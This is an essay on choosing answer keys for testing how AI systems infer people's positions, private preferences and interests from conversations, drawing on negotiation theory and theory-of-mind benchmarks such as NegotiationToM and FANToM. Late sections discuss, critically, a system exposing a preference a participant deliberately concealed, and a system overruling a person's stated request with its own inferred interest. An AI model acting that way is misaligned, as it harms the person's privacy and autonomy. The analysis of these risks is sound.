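# Positions, private preferences or interests: choosing the right answer when scoring what an AI infers about people in a conversation

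## Three possible right answers: what people say, what they prefer, and why

Stake inference means working out from a conversation what each participant stands to gain or lose, depending on how the matter under discussion turns out. People do this all the time. For example, someone in a meeting might realize that a colleague who keeps objecting to a new rota is afraid of missing the last bus home. A language model can attempt the same thing with a transcript.

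To score a system on stake inference, you need an answer key, the set of answers that count as correct. This key is hard to write because "what is at stake for her" might mean what she asked for, what she would choose if nobody were listening, or her reason for that choice. The target is whichever of these the inference has to match.

The right answer could be a participant's position, private preference or interest. A position is what the participant says they want or will accept. A private preference is how they rank or weigh the available outcomes, whether or not they say so. An interest is the need, goal or concern that explains a preference and that other outcomes might also satisfy. If only one outcome could satisfy an interest, there would be little point in separating it from the preference.

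In *Harm to Others* (1984), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg explained having an interest in something as having a stake in it. In his account, people have a stake in a thing when they stand to gain or lose depending on how it fares. This sense of "interest" is broad enough to cover a rent agreement. Negotiation writers usually use the word in the narrower sense defined above, for the reason behind a demand.

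Feinberg's formula mentions neither talking nor wanting, but it doesn't settle which answer is right, because gains and losses have to be measured against some standard. A person who gets her first choice always gains if the standard is her own ranking of the outcomes, but she may gain very little if the standard is the need behind that ranking.

### The window and the orange

The distinction between positions and interests comes from negotiation theory. Its oldest well-known illustration is in Mary Parker Follett's *Constructive Conflict* (1925), a paper for a conference on personnel administration. Follett was in a small room in the Harvard Library when another reader wanted the window open and she wanted it shut. They opened a window in the next room, where nobody was sitting. Follett did not consider this a compromise, because neither of them had given anything up. She only wanted to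 keep the north wind off her, and the other reader only wanted more air, which could come from another window.

Follett, a New England reformer who wrote about industrial disputes, used the story to introduce what she called integration, an arrangement that satisfies both sides' desires. She contrasted it with domination, in which one side wins, and compromise, in which each side gives up part of what it wants. She expected conflict to return in another form after a compromise, because people are not content with part of what they want. To reach integration in the story, someone has to notice that the room can have more air without a draught, even though the window can't be both open and shut.

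Roger Fisher and William Ury, of the Harvard Negotiation Project, made the idea famous in their best-seller *Getting to Yes* (1981). In their retelling, the readers are two quarrelling men, and a librarian asks each of them why. *To Mary Parker Follett an apology from a fan* (Kluwer Mediation Blog, 2021) points out that readers can easily miss the book's debt to Follett, which is mentioned only in part of one sentence in the acknowledgements. Adding the librarian is a significant change, because Follett already knew her own reason, while the librarian has to ask the men for theirs. A system that has only a transcript can't learn people's reasons in either way, unless someone in the conversation happened to ask.

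One of the book's rules is to focus on interests, not positions. Fisher and Ury treat a position as something a person has decided on, and interests as what led the person to decide it. *Cooperative or Interest-Based Negotiation* (Folberg, Golann and colleagues, 2010), a textbook chapter for law students, defines positions as what you want and interests as why you want it. To find the interests behind a position, a negotiator asks "Why?", as the librarian did, to learn which needs, hopes, fears or desires the position serves, not to make the person justify it. Fisher and Ury also apply the distinction to the Sinai Peninsula. In 1978 Egypt and Israel held incompatible positions about who should occupy it, but Egypt cared about sovereignty and Israel about security, and the 1979 peace treaty addressed both.

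Most people now associate the distinction with a story about an orange. Two sisters quarrel over the only orange in the house and cut it in half. One squeezes her half and throws away the peel, and the other grates her peel for a cake and throws away the fruit. Harvard's Program on Negotiation's *Positional Bargaining Pitfalls* calls it a classic example. It is unclear who told the story first. O'Reilly's *Truth 4. Win–win, win–lose, and lose–lose negotiations* credits it to Follett, but this looks like a mix-up with her story of the library window, since Fisher and Ury thank her for that one and Kluwer Mediation Blog treats the two as separate. Mary Rowe (2004), in teaching notes at MIT, remarks that there are many stories of the orange. One of them is a classroom exercise, the Ugli Orange, which Butler (1993), in *Alphatec*, takes from a 1988 book by Lewicki and colleagues. In it, two players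 each need the entire supply of a scarce fruit, one for the rind and one for the juice.

The orange story is the more instructive of the two for someone writing an answer key. The sisters' positions are identical, so a key based on positions would have the same entry for both, while a key based on interests would have "juice" for one and "rind" for the other. Each sister is also being honest when she says she wants the whole orange, because she does prefer it to half.

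An answer key assumes that each participant had an interest of their own when they spoke, which a reader could get right or wrong. Follett might not have shared that assumption. Cohen (2020), in *A Labor Theory of Negotiation*, argues that negotiation scholars kept her word "integration" but changed its meaning. Follett had labour and management in mind, and hoped that they would come to hold new values in common by dealing with each other. By the 1980s and 1990s, the word meant discovering and trading what each individual already valued. Answer keys fit this later meaning much better. When people are still working out what they want as they talk, a key can at best record where they stood at a particular moment.

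### Why two levels are too few

Fisher and Ury distinguish positions from interests, and they treat "what you want" as a position. That phrase can mean either what a person says she wants or what she actually wants. The difference doesn't matter in the library and kitchen examples, where everyone speaks sincerely, but in many real conversations people conceal or misstate what they prefer.

Follett described another such case. During a wage dispute in Massachusetts, the lowest-paid women in an industry were earning about $8 or $9 a week, and two of their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. Nobody could seriously have expected to win such a rise at once, and Follett wrote that the employers were as far as ever from knowing what the women thought they ought to have. The women's position was $22.40. Their private preference was some lower figure that they would have thought right, which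 the employers could not infer from the demand. Their underlying interest was whatever they needed the money for.

She advised employers to look for "the real demand as against the demand put forward", and to tell the declared motive from the real one. This is already close to a three-level scheme of the demand someone makes, the demand they mean, and their motive. She added that people sometimes conceal a motive deliberately and are sometimes unaware of it themselves, so a gap between the levels doesn't prove bad faith.

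James White, a law professor, made a similar point against *Getting to Yes* in a 1984 review, which Folberg and colleagues reprint. White thought the book neglected the part of bargaining in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. He argued that part of a negotiator's job, in one sense, is to mislead the opponent, at least passively, about his own settling point, the least favourable deal he would take. In his reply, Fisher agreed that students should learn about bluffing, because they would certainly meet it, but said he was more concerned with what intelligent people ought to do. A settling point is a private preference, because it is a fact about which outcomes the negotiator would accept over no deal. It is not a position, since he has taken care not to state it, nor an interest, since it gives no reason for anything.

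Butler gives a good reason to distinguish private preferences from interests, in an account of two ways negotiators reach agreements that are better than splitting the difference. In logrolling, each side gives way on issues it cares less about in return for those it cares more about. A union might accept a no-strike clause in return for a raise. To propose such a trade, a mediator only has to know how each side ranks the issues. In bridging, the parties drop their original demands and find an arrangement that satisfies the concerns behind them, so the mediator has to know what those concerns are.

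Butler built a classroom exercise that separates what people prefer from why they prefer it. Two managers in the same company must agree on prices for three kinds of computer chip, which one division has to sell to the other. Each manager has a table showing the profit their division would make at each price. Each also privately wants a promotion to an overseas office, and will get it if their own division makes $210,000 on the deal. No combination of prices gets both divisions to that figure. But the marketing manager's division has an overseas post that needs an engineer, and the engineering manager's division has one that needs a marketer, so the managers can swap divisions and both be promoted, whatever the chips cost. A mediator who knew only the two profit tables would not find this solution. Butler reports that about 65% of pairs consider the overseas openings, and that most of those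 see the swap.

A person's preference often differs from the interest behind it because of what they believe. People rank outcomes by what they need and by what they expect each outcome to do for them, and those expectations can be wrong or incomplete. Folberg and colleagues include an example from the negotiation scholars David Lax and James Sebenius, in which a singer and the owner of a concert hall were stuck because the singer demanded a higher fee than the owner's best offer. The singer expected a full house, while the owner expected to fill half the seats. They settled on a modest fixed fee plus a share of the ticket receipts, which both were happy to accept given their expectations. The singer's insistence on a large fixed fee reflected a forecast about ticket sales as much as any need for money.

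Interests are also more complicated than the orange example suggests. According to the same textbook chapter, people in most disputes have several interests of varying intensity, some economic and others about the relationship, feeling respected or having a fair hearing. People want money for the sake of something else, so the chapter advises finding out what they would use it for. Asking "why?" about almost any interest turns up another one, so whoever writes the key has to decide where to stop. Critics have doubted whether positions and interests can be cleanly separated at all. The two are still distinct enough to build keys with, and a small example is the easiest way to see how they differ.

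### Three tenants and a workshop

Ana, Ben and Chloe share a rented workshop and meet to settle four issues: who has the place on Saturdays, how to divide the rent, whether to set a noise limit, and whether to open on weekday evenings.

Ana demands the Saturday slot, and if a friend asked her in confidence, she would still rank Saturdays first. She wants it because her customers work on weekdays and cannot come during the day. Opening in the evening would meet that need better, since she could see customers on several days a week instead of one, but she has not realized this.

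Ben spends the meeting pressing for a noise limit, but he privately cares most about the rent because he is short of money, which he has not told the other two.

Chloe asks for a fair share of the rent. She also ranks the rent first in private, because she wants predictable costs.

Suppose a tester gives a system the transcript and asks which issue matters most to each tenant. The tester could write any of three answer keys.

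| Participant | Key made of positions | Key made of private preferences | Key made of interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Saturday slot | Saturday slot | Evening opening |
| Ben | Noise limit | Rent share | Rent share |
| Chloe | Rent share | Rent share | Rent share |

The entries under interests took an extra step. Ana's interest is reaching customers who work on weekdays, Ben's is getting by on little money, and Chloe's is knowing what she will have to pay. None of these is an issue on anybody's agenda, so the tester has to work out which of the four issues would serve each interest best. That takes knowledge of the world as well as of the person. If Ana's customers were parents who put small children to bed at seven, evening opening would do little for her, and her entry would have to change even though her interest had not.

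The right answer also changes for different reasons in Ben's case and Ana's. Ben's stated demand misrepresents his ranking, so his answer changes between positions and private preferences, and someone who spoke with him frankly would learn his real ranking. Ana has stated her preference frankly, so her answer changes only when the answer key is based on interests. The option she chose serves her goal less well than another already on the agenda.

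In Chloe's row, the choice of answer key makes no difference for this question, but it would for a question about a fair rent share that changed every month. That arrangement would give her what she asked for but not the predictable costs she wanted it for.

The question "Which issue matters most to this person?" can reasonably be read in all three ways, so its wording does not help the tester choose among the keys. If the tester showed Ana the answer "evening opening", she would probably say that it was wrong and that she had asked for Saturdays. She might well change her mind if someone explained the reasoning.

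## Choosing the target from what the inference will be used for

A tester can choose among the three answer keys by first naming the specific decision that somebody will make with the system's answer, such as whether to put a proposal to a vote on Thursday. An aim like "understanding the tenants better" is too vague to help.

The target is the fact the decision depends on. To find it, the tester can then imagine changing one fact about a participant, leaving the others alone, and see whether the decision ought to change. Ben argued for a noise limit while privately caring most about the rent. If he had privately cared most about noise but said exactly the same things, the minutes of the meeting should be the same, so whoever writes them doesn't need his private preference. It does matter to someone counting likely votes on a new way of splitting the rent, because it might change their count.

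### Four uses of the same conversation

People read minutes to find out what each person asked for and agreed to, often so that they can hold each other to it. The target is therefore the position. If a system wrote that Ben's priority was his share of the rent, it would correctly identify his private preference but misreport the meeting. Ana and Chloe wouldn't remember him asking for that, and he might have to tell them that he is short of money. An answer about interests would cause a different problem. If the minutes recorded Ana as asking for evening opening, the others could open the workshop in the evenings, give the Saturdays to somebody else, and believe that they had granted her request.

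To predict who will accept a proposal, a system has to infer private preferences. Suppose a proposal sets the strict noise limit Ben demanded but charges each tenant a third of the rent, which is more than he can afford. A system that relied on positions would predict that he would vote for it, and the others might sign a new lease counting on his support. A system that relied on interests would be wrong about Ana. If Chloe offered her evening opening in return for the Saturdays, the system would predict that Ana would accept because the deal would suit her customers better, but she would turn it down because she hasn't noticed that benefit.

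Víctor Martínez Reyes, who writes on negotiation for managers, gives a reason why acceptance follows preference. In *The False Promise of Principled Negotiations* (2015), Reyes writes that someone haggling over a car says yes when they believe they will be better off with the deal than without it. Only the belief at that moment matters, so a prediction that the buyer would say yes is still right even if the buyer regrets the purchase a day later.

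A ranking of the four issues therefore won't be enough to predict Ben's vote. He will compare the whole proposal with having no agreement, so the key has to include that outcome too. The voting method may also matter. In its summary of *Getting to Yes*, Harvard's Program on Negotiation warns that people who bargain over positions become reluctant to back down because they want to save face. After arguing for a noise limit all evening, Ben might not feel able to raise his hand for a proposal without one, even if it cut his rent. A key for predicting votes should record what he would choose in the setting where he will vote, taking any embarrassment into account.

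When the inference will be used to devise options that nobody has raised, the target is the interest. Ana could visit her customers at home on weekday evenings, which would require neither the Saturday slot nor longer opening hours. If she wanted Saturdays because she had another job during the week, she would rank the issues the same way, but home visits would probably be useless to her. The tenants could also let a spare bench to a fourth person, which would lower Ben's rent without raising anyone else's. A system that answered "Saturday slot" for Ana would be right about what she said and what she prefers, but its answer would lead the group to look for ways to divide up Saturdays.

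Some new deals can be found without knowing people's interests. If a system will only look for logrolling trades among the issues on the agenda, the tester can score only private preferences. The same target works for a method described in McGraw-Hill Education's *Strategy and Tactics of Integrative Negotiation*, a teaching manual for a negotiation textbook. In this method, one person gets their way and compensates the other in some unrelated form, so they have to know how much compensation would be enough.

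Speaking for an absent participant is harder, because there is a reason to choose each of the three targets. Suppose Ana misses the next meeting and a system represents her. Chloe repeats her offer of evening opening in return for the Saturdays. Ana's position and private preference are both reasons to refuse, but her interest is a reason to accept.

A representative that sticks to positions says only what Ana has authorized, and the others can check its statements against what they heard from her. It also reveals nothing she kept private. But it has no answer when somebody raises a subject she never discussed.

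Private preferences come closest to what the absent person would have done in the room. But a system that used them to represent Ben would drop the noise limit and press for lower rent, revealing what he had chosen to conceal.

Knowing people's interests helps most when a new proposal comes up. Suppose Chloe were absent and the others suggested a rent that was lower on average but rose and fell with the heating bill. Knowing that she wants "a fair share" wouldn't settle whether she would accept it, but knowing that she wants predictable costs would. The danger of relying on interests is that the others could take away Ana's Saturdays while she is absent and justify it as being for her own good.

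The representative could sensibly agree only to what Ana has said she would accept, and use her inferred interests to choose which proposals to bring back to her. This works if the group can wait for an answer. If the tenants have to decide that evening, the representative should probably follow her private preference, since it is closest to the vote she would have cast. The tester will need separate questions for what the representative may agree to and what it should refer back, because the same answer could be right for one and wrong for the other.

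### The case for interests as the default

Many negotiation writers advise people to look for interests almost everywhere. A tester who followed this advice would score inferences against people's interests unless there was a special reason not to, rather than choosing the target case by case.

Fisher and Ury argued for this mainly by describing the problems that arise when people bargain over positions. According to a summary by Harvard's Program on Negotiation, they reach unwise agreements because they are defending a demand and lose sight of what else they might gain. They take too long because each side does better by opening with an extreme demand and conceding slowly. They also damage their relationship by turning the negotiation into a contest of wills.

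Lax and Sebenius (1986) summarize the case for interests in their title, *Interests: The Measure of Negotiation*. On this view, negotiators should judge a deal by how well it serves their interests, and getting what they demanded has no value in itself. They cite work on measuring how much of one objective a negotiator would give up for another. Measuring interests this way relies on preferences, so the two targets are less independent in practice than their definitions suggest.

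Supporters of this approach use the word "interest" broadly. The Program on Negotiation's description of *The Manager as Negotiator*, a later book by the same pair, includes important relationships among a manager's interests. The McGraw-Hill manual divides interests into four kinds: the substance of the deal, the negotiation process, the relationship, and principles such as fairness. People can value any of these for its own sake or for what it will bring them later. Chloe may want her rent share to be fair as a matter of principle. She would then object to a cheap share that left Ben paying too much, even if her own costs were predictable.

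Psychology also offers some support. De Dreu (2014), reviewing research on how people make deals, concludes that negotiators reach mutually beneficial agreements more easily when they take a long view of their own and others' interests than when they concentrate on competing positions, although he calls this mentally taxing. Focusing on interests is still standard advice. EDR Blog's *Understanding and identifying different kinds of interests* (2025), from the University of Utah, recommends it in conflict, in collaboration and "in life in general".

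This is a good argument for using interests when the purpose is to find a better deal, but it doesn't extend easily to the other uses. Somebody writing minutes is not trying to improve the deal, and somebody predicting a vote has to take the voters as they are. The advice also suits negotiators better than systems, because a negotiator who guesses Ana's reason wrongly will soon find out from her, while a system that has only the transcript may never be corrected.

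### Ambiguity, group demands and values

Provis (1996), in *Interests vs positions*, argued that emphasizing interests to the exclusion of positions can be counterproductive, partly because both words are ambiguous. In ordinary English, "her interest" can mean something she cares about or something that would be good for her. Evening opening would be good for Ana's business, but she doesn't currently care about it, so two people writing an answer key could give her different entries even if they agreed about every fact. "Position" can likewise mean an opening demand that a person expects to abandon or a line that they won't cross. A tester can mostly fix this by giving written definitions to everyone who labels the transcripts. The tester also has to include the definitions with the score, or readers will supply their own.

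Provis also pointed out that positions play a part in communication and in bargaining between groups. "I want Saturdays" gives the other tenants something definite to accept or refuse, unlike "I need to reach my customers." In a group, the demand may be all the members have in common. The anthropologist Kevin Avruch notes that people in a group never share interests and values uniformly (Avruch (2006), in *Toward an Expanded "Canon" of Negotiation Theory*). If forty workers vote to demand an earlier end to the shift, some may want to collect their children from school and others to avoid the traffic. Their delegate has a mandate for the earlier finish. An answer key that listed a single interest for "the workers" would have to pick one faction's reason and ignore the other. Interests are still the right target for a mediator, who would want to know both reasons because an earlier finish might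 not be the only way to satisfy them.

Provis's remaining objection is that some negotiations depend partly on values and perceptions. Avruch gives a good example of a dispute over values, in which two deeply religious parents from different traditions must decide in which faith to raise their child. They can't sensibly alternate by month, and if each believes that only one tradition leads to heaven, neither has anything to trade. They could pick whichever religion would help the child get on in society, but Avruch expects that this would offend both of them because it treats faith as a means to worldly advantage.

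Dean Pruitt and Sung Hee Kim, whose textbook Avruch discusses, would reply that values are just deeper interests. They picture each person's interests as a branching tree, with basic needs such as identity and security at the deepest level, and advise the parties to move up and down their trees until they find interests that one arrangement could satisfy. Avruch is doubtful, because both parents need religious meaning in their lives and knowing that brings them no closer to a decision. He concedes that people bargain over values in some settings, such as legislatures, and admits that he has no decisive answer to whether this couple can negotiate at all. He also reports that in conflict resolution workshops his colleague Wallace Warfield ran in Rwanda after the genocide, Hutu and Tutsi participants could negotiate over interests in an exercise about a conflict within an organization, but struggled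 to find common ground on genocide and forgiveness.

Avruch seems right about the couple. If a parent is convinced that only one upbringing is acceptable, the person writing the answer key should record the preference and the conviction together instead of inventing a more flexible need behind them.

Disputes about perceptions call for a different remedy. If Ana and Ben disagree about how loud her sander is, they may both want a room where people can talk. A list of their interests would then show no conflict, and a sound meter would help them more than a new option would. Beyond Intractability, a newsletter on conflict, treats misunderstandings and factual disputes as complications separate from the interests, values and rights that a conflict is fundamentally about. A tester who wants to know why two people disagree may therefore need a fourth answer key, for what each of them believes.

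### Later critics: one method for every purpose

Reyes objects to the claim in *Getting to Yes* that its method is an all-purpose strategy. He argues that a negotiator's goal should determine the strategy, and that goals vary too much for any one strategy to suit them all. A buyer and a seller exchange things that exist apart from either of them, but two people negotiating a marriage, or two companies negotiating a merger, are negotiating the relationship itself. Reyes asks how anyone could build trade-offs out of honesty, commitment or love. He also defends haggling. Both the car buyer and the dealer gain from a voluntary sale, so it is a mistake to describe positional bargaining as a game that one side must lose.

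His evidence about mergers is less convincing. He cites a figure that more than 70% of mergers and acquisitions bring shareholders no benefit, and he puts much of the blame on the method that negotiators have learned. But mergers can fail for many reasons unrelated to bargaining, and he doesn't compare these negotiators with others who learned a different method. Supporters of negotiating over interests can also answer that their lists of interests already include relationships and principles. That is a fair reply to his examples, but it doesn't refute his main point that the goal should determine how people negotiate. If he is right, the goal should also determine what a tester counts as a correct reading of people.

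In Indisputably's *Problems with the System of Negotiation Models, Part 1*, John Lande, who has taught negotiation to law students, describes asking lawyers for detailed accounts of the cases they had settled most recently. Some cases fitted the textbook models of positional or interest-based negotiation neatly, and others did not. When he tried to sort them, he had to define the models precisely, and he concluded that they were incoherent, especially the interest-based one. Each model groups several kinds of behaviour that theorists expect to occur together, such as exchanging offers, making partisan legal arguments and acting tough. Real negotiators combine behaviours from different models, behave differently on different issues and change as the case goes on.

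The best reply to Lande is that an answer key doesn't need the bundles. A lawyer can act tough and exchange offers for a client who has a good reason for the demand, and the demand is still distinct from the reason. But Lande's findings do suggest that the key should have an entry for each issue at a stated point in the conversation, rather than one label for each person. He also found that students tend to equate positional negotiation with being tough and interest-based negotiation with being nice. Transcript labelers could easily make the same mistake and look for needs only behind pleasant participants' demands.

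### When a participant has hidden a preference

A tester who wants to predict votes has a good reason to score a system against private preferences. But Ben concealed his on purpose, so a tester who rewards the system for answering "rent share" is rewarding it for exposing him.

People often have sensible reasons to keep their preferences and interests private. Avruch quotes the negotiation scholar Leigh Thompson advising against revealing one's settling point, on the grounds that negotiation is about strategy, not trust. The McGraw-Hill manual generally favours openness but acknowledges that revealing interests is not always to one's advantage. If Ana and Chloe learned how badly Ben needed cheaper rent, they could offer him a small reduction and demand his agreement on everything else. A wrong guess could also hurt him, because he would have to deny a rumour about his finances.

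On the other hand, the system uses only what Ben said in front of everyone, and a perceptive colleague might have guessed the same thing. Ben might even benefit, because a mediator who knew his real ranking could suggest that he drop the noise limit in return for lower rent, a trade he would be glad to make.

The tester should write down who will receive the answer, along with the decision it will inform. A mediator and an opponent could both want to know how Ben will vote, and the tester would use the same target and answer key for both, but the opponent would use the answer against him. It also helps to score what a system can infer separately from what it discloses. On a plain accuracy test, a system that works out Ben's ranking but declines to tell Ana would get no credit, the same as a system that couldn't work it out. If the system will serve people on opposite sides of a negotiation,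 the tester can count declining as the correct response to some questions.

### When a system overrules what someone said

When the target is interests, the system may instead substitute its own judgement for the participant's. Ana asked for Saturdays, and a system that acts on "evening opening" replaces her request with its own estimate of what would suit her better.

A system will sometimes understand a person's needs better than she does. Reyes says that people often do not know what is good for them, and the McGraw-Hill manual says that an experienced negotiator may have to help an inexperienced one discover her underlying needs. But the inexperienced negotiator makes the discovery herself and can still say no. A system that replaces a person's request with its own conclusion is paternalistic even when the conclusion is correct.

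The conclusion may also be wrong in a way nobody could detect from the transcript. Perhaps Ana looks after her father in the evenings and didn't mention it because nobody asked. Opening in the evenings would still help her reach her customers, so the system would be scored as right if the key listed only that interest, even though Ana would have good reason to refuse. The interest that explains a person's demand may not be the one that matters most to them when an alternative is proposed.

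A system can avoid most of this harm by reporting Ana's request as she made it and adding the inferred interest as a question. Ana could quickly say whether her customers would come on weekday evenings. A tester can require this by giving credit for an inferred interest only when the system also reports the stated position.

### From use to target

For each use, the table gives the target and a question more precise than "Which issue matters most to this person?"

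| Use of the answer | Target | Question for the system |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a record of the meeting | Position | What did Ben ask for, and what did he agree to? |
| Predicting who will accept a proposal | Private preference | Would Ben choose this proposal over no agreement? |
| Finding trades among issues on the agenda | Private preference | What would Ben give up to pay less rent? |
| Devising options nobody has raised | Interest | What does Ana need that something other than Saturdays could provide? |
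| Speaking for an absent participant: making commitments | Position; private preference if the decision cannot wait | What has Ana said she would accept? If there is no time to ask her, how would she vote? |
| Speaking for an absent participant: referring proposals back | Interest | Which new proposals might meet Ana's needs well enough to ask her about? |

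## Scoring against what participants said

A tester needs only the transcript to build an answer key of positions. People who were not at the meeting read it and write down what each participant asked for and agreed to, producing what are called third-party labels. These readers could easily be wrong about what Ben privately prefers, since he never mentioned being short of money, but they can report what he said as well as anyone.

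### Labelling a transcript

The tester writes questions about each participant and fixes the point in the conversation that the questions refer to. Several readers then answer without conferring. They copy out the words that support each answer, or write "not stated" if they find none. The tester measures how often the readers agree and settles their differences by going back to the words.

Part of a key for the workshop meeting, covering the first half hour, might look like this.

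| Participant | Question | Label | Supporting words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | What does she want done with the Saturday slot? | She wants it herself | "I need the Saturdays" |
| Ben | Which issue does he call most important? | Noise limit | "Noise comes first for me" |
| Ben | What does he want done about the rent? | Not stated | None |
| Chloe | What does she want done about the rent? | A fair share, no amount given | "I just want a fair share" |
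| Chloe | Does she accept evening opening? | Not stated | None |

Ben's entry for the rent is "not stated", although the rent is what he cares about most. A reader might suspect this if Ben went quiet whenever the subject came up, but a key of positions shouldn't include suspicions. Having to quote also stops readers from adding to what people said. They can't write that Chloe wants to pay a third just because there are three tenants, since she never said so.

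Quoting the words that support a label can also expose a doubtful one. The forum post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* describes a doubtful label in FANToM, a 2023 test in which people join and leave a group conversation and a model has to work out who knows what. Collin tells Elena about his family's New Year's Eve tradition, and Elena leaves. Nina comes in, saying that she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition, because she wasn't there when he described it. A model answered that he believes she does know, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. The post describes this answer as reasonable, and it is hard to disagree. If the people who wrote the key had had to quote their evidence, they would probably have noticed the greeting.

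The tester can also ask the system to quote the words that support its answer, but should score the quote and the answer together. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) had eight models choose answer-and-reason pairs. Every model chose the right reason with a wrong answer more often than the right answer with a wrong reason. A system might therefore quote the line in which Ben demands a noise limit and still get his demand wrong.

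The readers' quotations should stay out of the prompt. Chung and colleagues retested Jev, a model that picks from fixed options, on questions it had got wrong. Its accuracy was 10% when they asked again without changes, and 71% when they attached a supporting reason to the right answer and another to a wrong answer.

Fleiss's kappa is the usual measure of agreement among several readers. It is their agreement above chance as a fraction of the maximum possible above chance. The formula is κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where P is the share of pairs of readers who gave the same label and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. If readers used four labels equally often, Pₑ would be 0.25. If 84% of pairs matched, kappa would be 0.59 / 0.75, or about 0.79.

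### From assigned priorities to stated ones

The main example of this kind of key is built on *CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021), a set of 1,030 negotiations over camping supplies. In each negotiation, two people recruited online played campsite neighbours who had to divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. The researchers gave each player a random order of priority, with 5 points for every package of the top item, 4 for the middle one and 3 for the lowest, and paid a small bonus for each point. Before negotiating, the players watched a training video and wrote down reasons why they might want the items in that order.

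The players' priorities are thus on file, but they are not what the best-known test based on the corpus asks about. Chan, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NegotiationToM*, set out to test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people want, believe and intend. They distinguish a "global" order of desire, which the player received before the talk, from a "local" order, which a reader can gather from the dialogue so far. They score models on the local order. Although they call it "desire", it is really a position, because it depends on what the player has said. (Other researchers have models predict the assigned order instead, as in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026), which makes private preferences the target.)

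Five graduate students labelled 395 of the dialogues. After each round they recorded which item each player seemed to want most, second and least, choosing "not given" where the conversation hadn't shown it. Chan and colleagues checked the students' work on the first 100 rounds and explained their typical mistakes to them. Agreement (kappa) was about 79% overall. On the "desire" labels, it was 83% for the top item, 79% for the lowest and 72% for the middle one.

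A dialogue printed in the paper shows how the labels change. The two players begin by asking each other what they need, and one says they need all three items, so the labels stay at "not given". In the third round, the other player says they really need food and don't care much for water, and proposes taking three firewood, two food and one water. The label ranks food first, firewood second and water third. In the fourth round, the same player asks for three firewood, one food and one water, and the label moves firewood above food, although the priorities on that player's card have not changed.

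The third and fourth rounds also show that the students needed a rule about offers. The player asked for more firewood than food both times, but the students seem to have gone by the words "I really need food" in the third round and by the quantities in the fourth. Either approach is sensible, but someone else labelling the same dialogue might have put firewood first from the start. One of the worked examples that Chan and colleagues gave to the models draws a complete ranking from a statement and an offer. A player says they need firewood most and suggests taking two firewood, two food and one water, and the answer puts food second and water last.

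Inferring a player's ranking of the items from an offer is risky because people make offers for tactical reasons. The training video had advised the players to start with high demands, and someone might ask for an item just to have something to give up later. It is safer to ask one question about which item the player said they needed most and another about the quantities they asked for.

Scorers also need a rule for things that follow from what someone said. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4 would sometimes name a player's top and bottom items correctly, then answer that there was no information about the middle one. They treat this as a failure of deduction, and with only three items the middle one does follow by elimination. But a scorer who counts only explicit statements might accept GPT-4's answer, since the player never mentioned that item. Either rule is reasonable, as long as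 readers and systems receive the same instructions.

### How well people and models have scored

An answer on NegotiationToM counts as correct only if all three ranks are right. Three computer science students scored 91.14% on the "desire" questions by majority vote, while the best model in the 2024 paper, GPT-4 prompted to think step by step, scored 63.29%. When Chan and colleagues required correct answers throughout a conversation, the students scored 75.44% and GPT-4 scored 17.72%.

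Those models are now obsolete. In *XToM*, Chan, Yim and colleagues (2025) tested newer ones on 300 of the dialogues. In English, Qwen3-235B scored 66.67% with a step-by-step prompt, DeepSeek R1 66.50% and GPT-4o 55.80%. Because the sample was smaller, the comparison with GPT-4 is rough. The paper also reports a kappa of 95%, but this measures whether reviewers agreed that the translations were good enough, not whether the labels for the players' priorities were reliable.

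The 2025 scores are probably out of date as well. On FANToM, a related test, the best score in 2023 was 12.3 on a strict measure that requires right answers to every question about a scenario. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reran a sample with a different grading method, and GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, against 87.5 for people. Identifying stated priorities is a different task, but after such a rise on FANToM it would be a mistake to quote 67% as the limit of what models can do on NegotiationToM.

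Scores also depend heavily on the form of the question. Using the same dialogues and labels each time, and without step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 scored 62.77% when Chan and colleagues asked about all three ranks together, 40.01% when they asked about each rank separately, and 20.10% when it had to pick a whole ranking from a list of coded options. Testers should therefore publish the exact question with the score.

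It also helps to report different kinds of mistake separately. The models in the 2024 paper often named an item when the right answer was "not given". In meeting minutes, this would mean attributing to somebody a demand they never made, which is usually worse than leaving one out. Some newer models may make the opposite mistake. In the rerun of FANToM, GPT-5.5 tended not to list people as knowing something unless they had explicitly confirmed it, even when they had plainly heard it.

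### Clear words and sincere words

When the answer key records the positions participants stated, a good score is evidence that a system understood the conversation and kept up with it. Translating the conversation is a simple way to check understanding. In *XToM*, DeepSeek R1's score on the "desire" questions fell from 66.50% in English to 55.17% in Japanese. The campers wanted the same things in both versions, so the difference must come from how well the model handled the text. Asking the questions again after each round tests whether the system notices when somebody changes their demand.

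The score can't measure whether the system detected a bluff. In a sample dialogue from Chawla and colleagues, a player whose priorities, from highest to lowest, were food, firewood and water begins by asking for firewood. When the other player asks for water, the first player replies that "Water is a little important to us too though", and soon afterwards offers to give up all the water in return for all the food. The player may have claimed to need water to make that concession look more generous. If the tester had asked after the first request which item this player had put first, firewood would have been scored as correct. A system that guessed food would have been marked wrong, even though food was the player's top priority.

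High agreement between readers doesn't solve this problem. Suppose five readers all record that Ben called noise his top priority. They agree because he said so clearly, and they would agree just as much if he were lying. Adding readers usually helps when their mistakes are independent, because the mistakes tend to cancel out. Here they all have the same transcript, so a good bluff would fool them all. A clumsy bluff might make some readers hesitate and so lower the agreement.

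In the campsite negotiations, Chawla and colleagues had three experts label the tactics in part of the corpus, including pleas on behalf of other people, such as a player's children needing food. Agreement on this label was 0.89 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, and was higher than for any other tactic. The players had been told to imagine the trip, so the hungry children may not have existed, but the experts could still see that a player was pleading for somebody else.

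Low agreement is more informative because it is a sign that the words or the instructions are unclear. The same experts reached only 0.42 agreement on whether a remark showed empathy, and the researchers left that label out of their analysis.

Questions about what one participant believes about another can have the same problem. Chan and colleagues also ask what each player thinks the other's priorities are. In the dialogue they print, the labels for these beliefs always match what the other player has just stated or implied. That is reasonable if the listener believed the speaker, but a suspicious listener might have privately concluded that the demand for firewood was a bluff.

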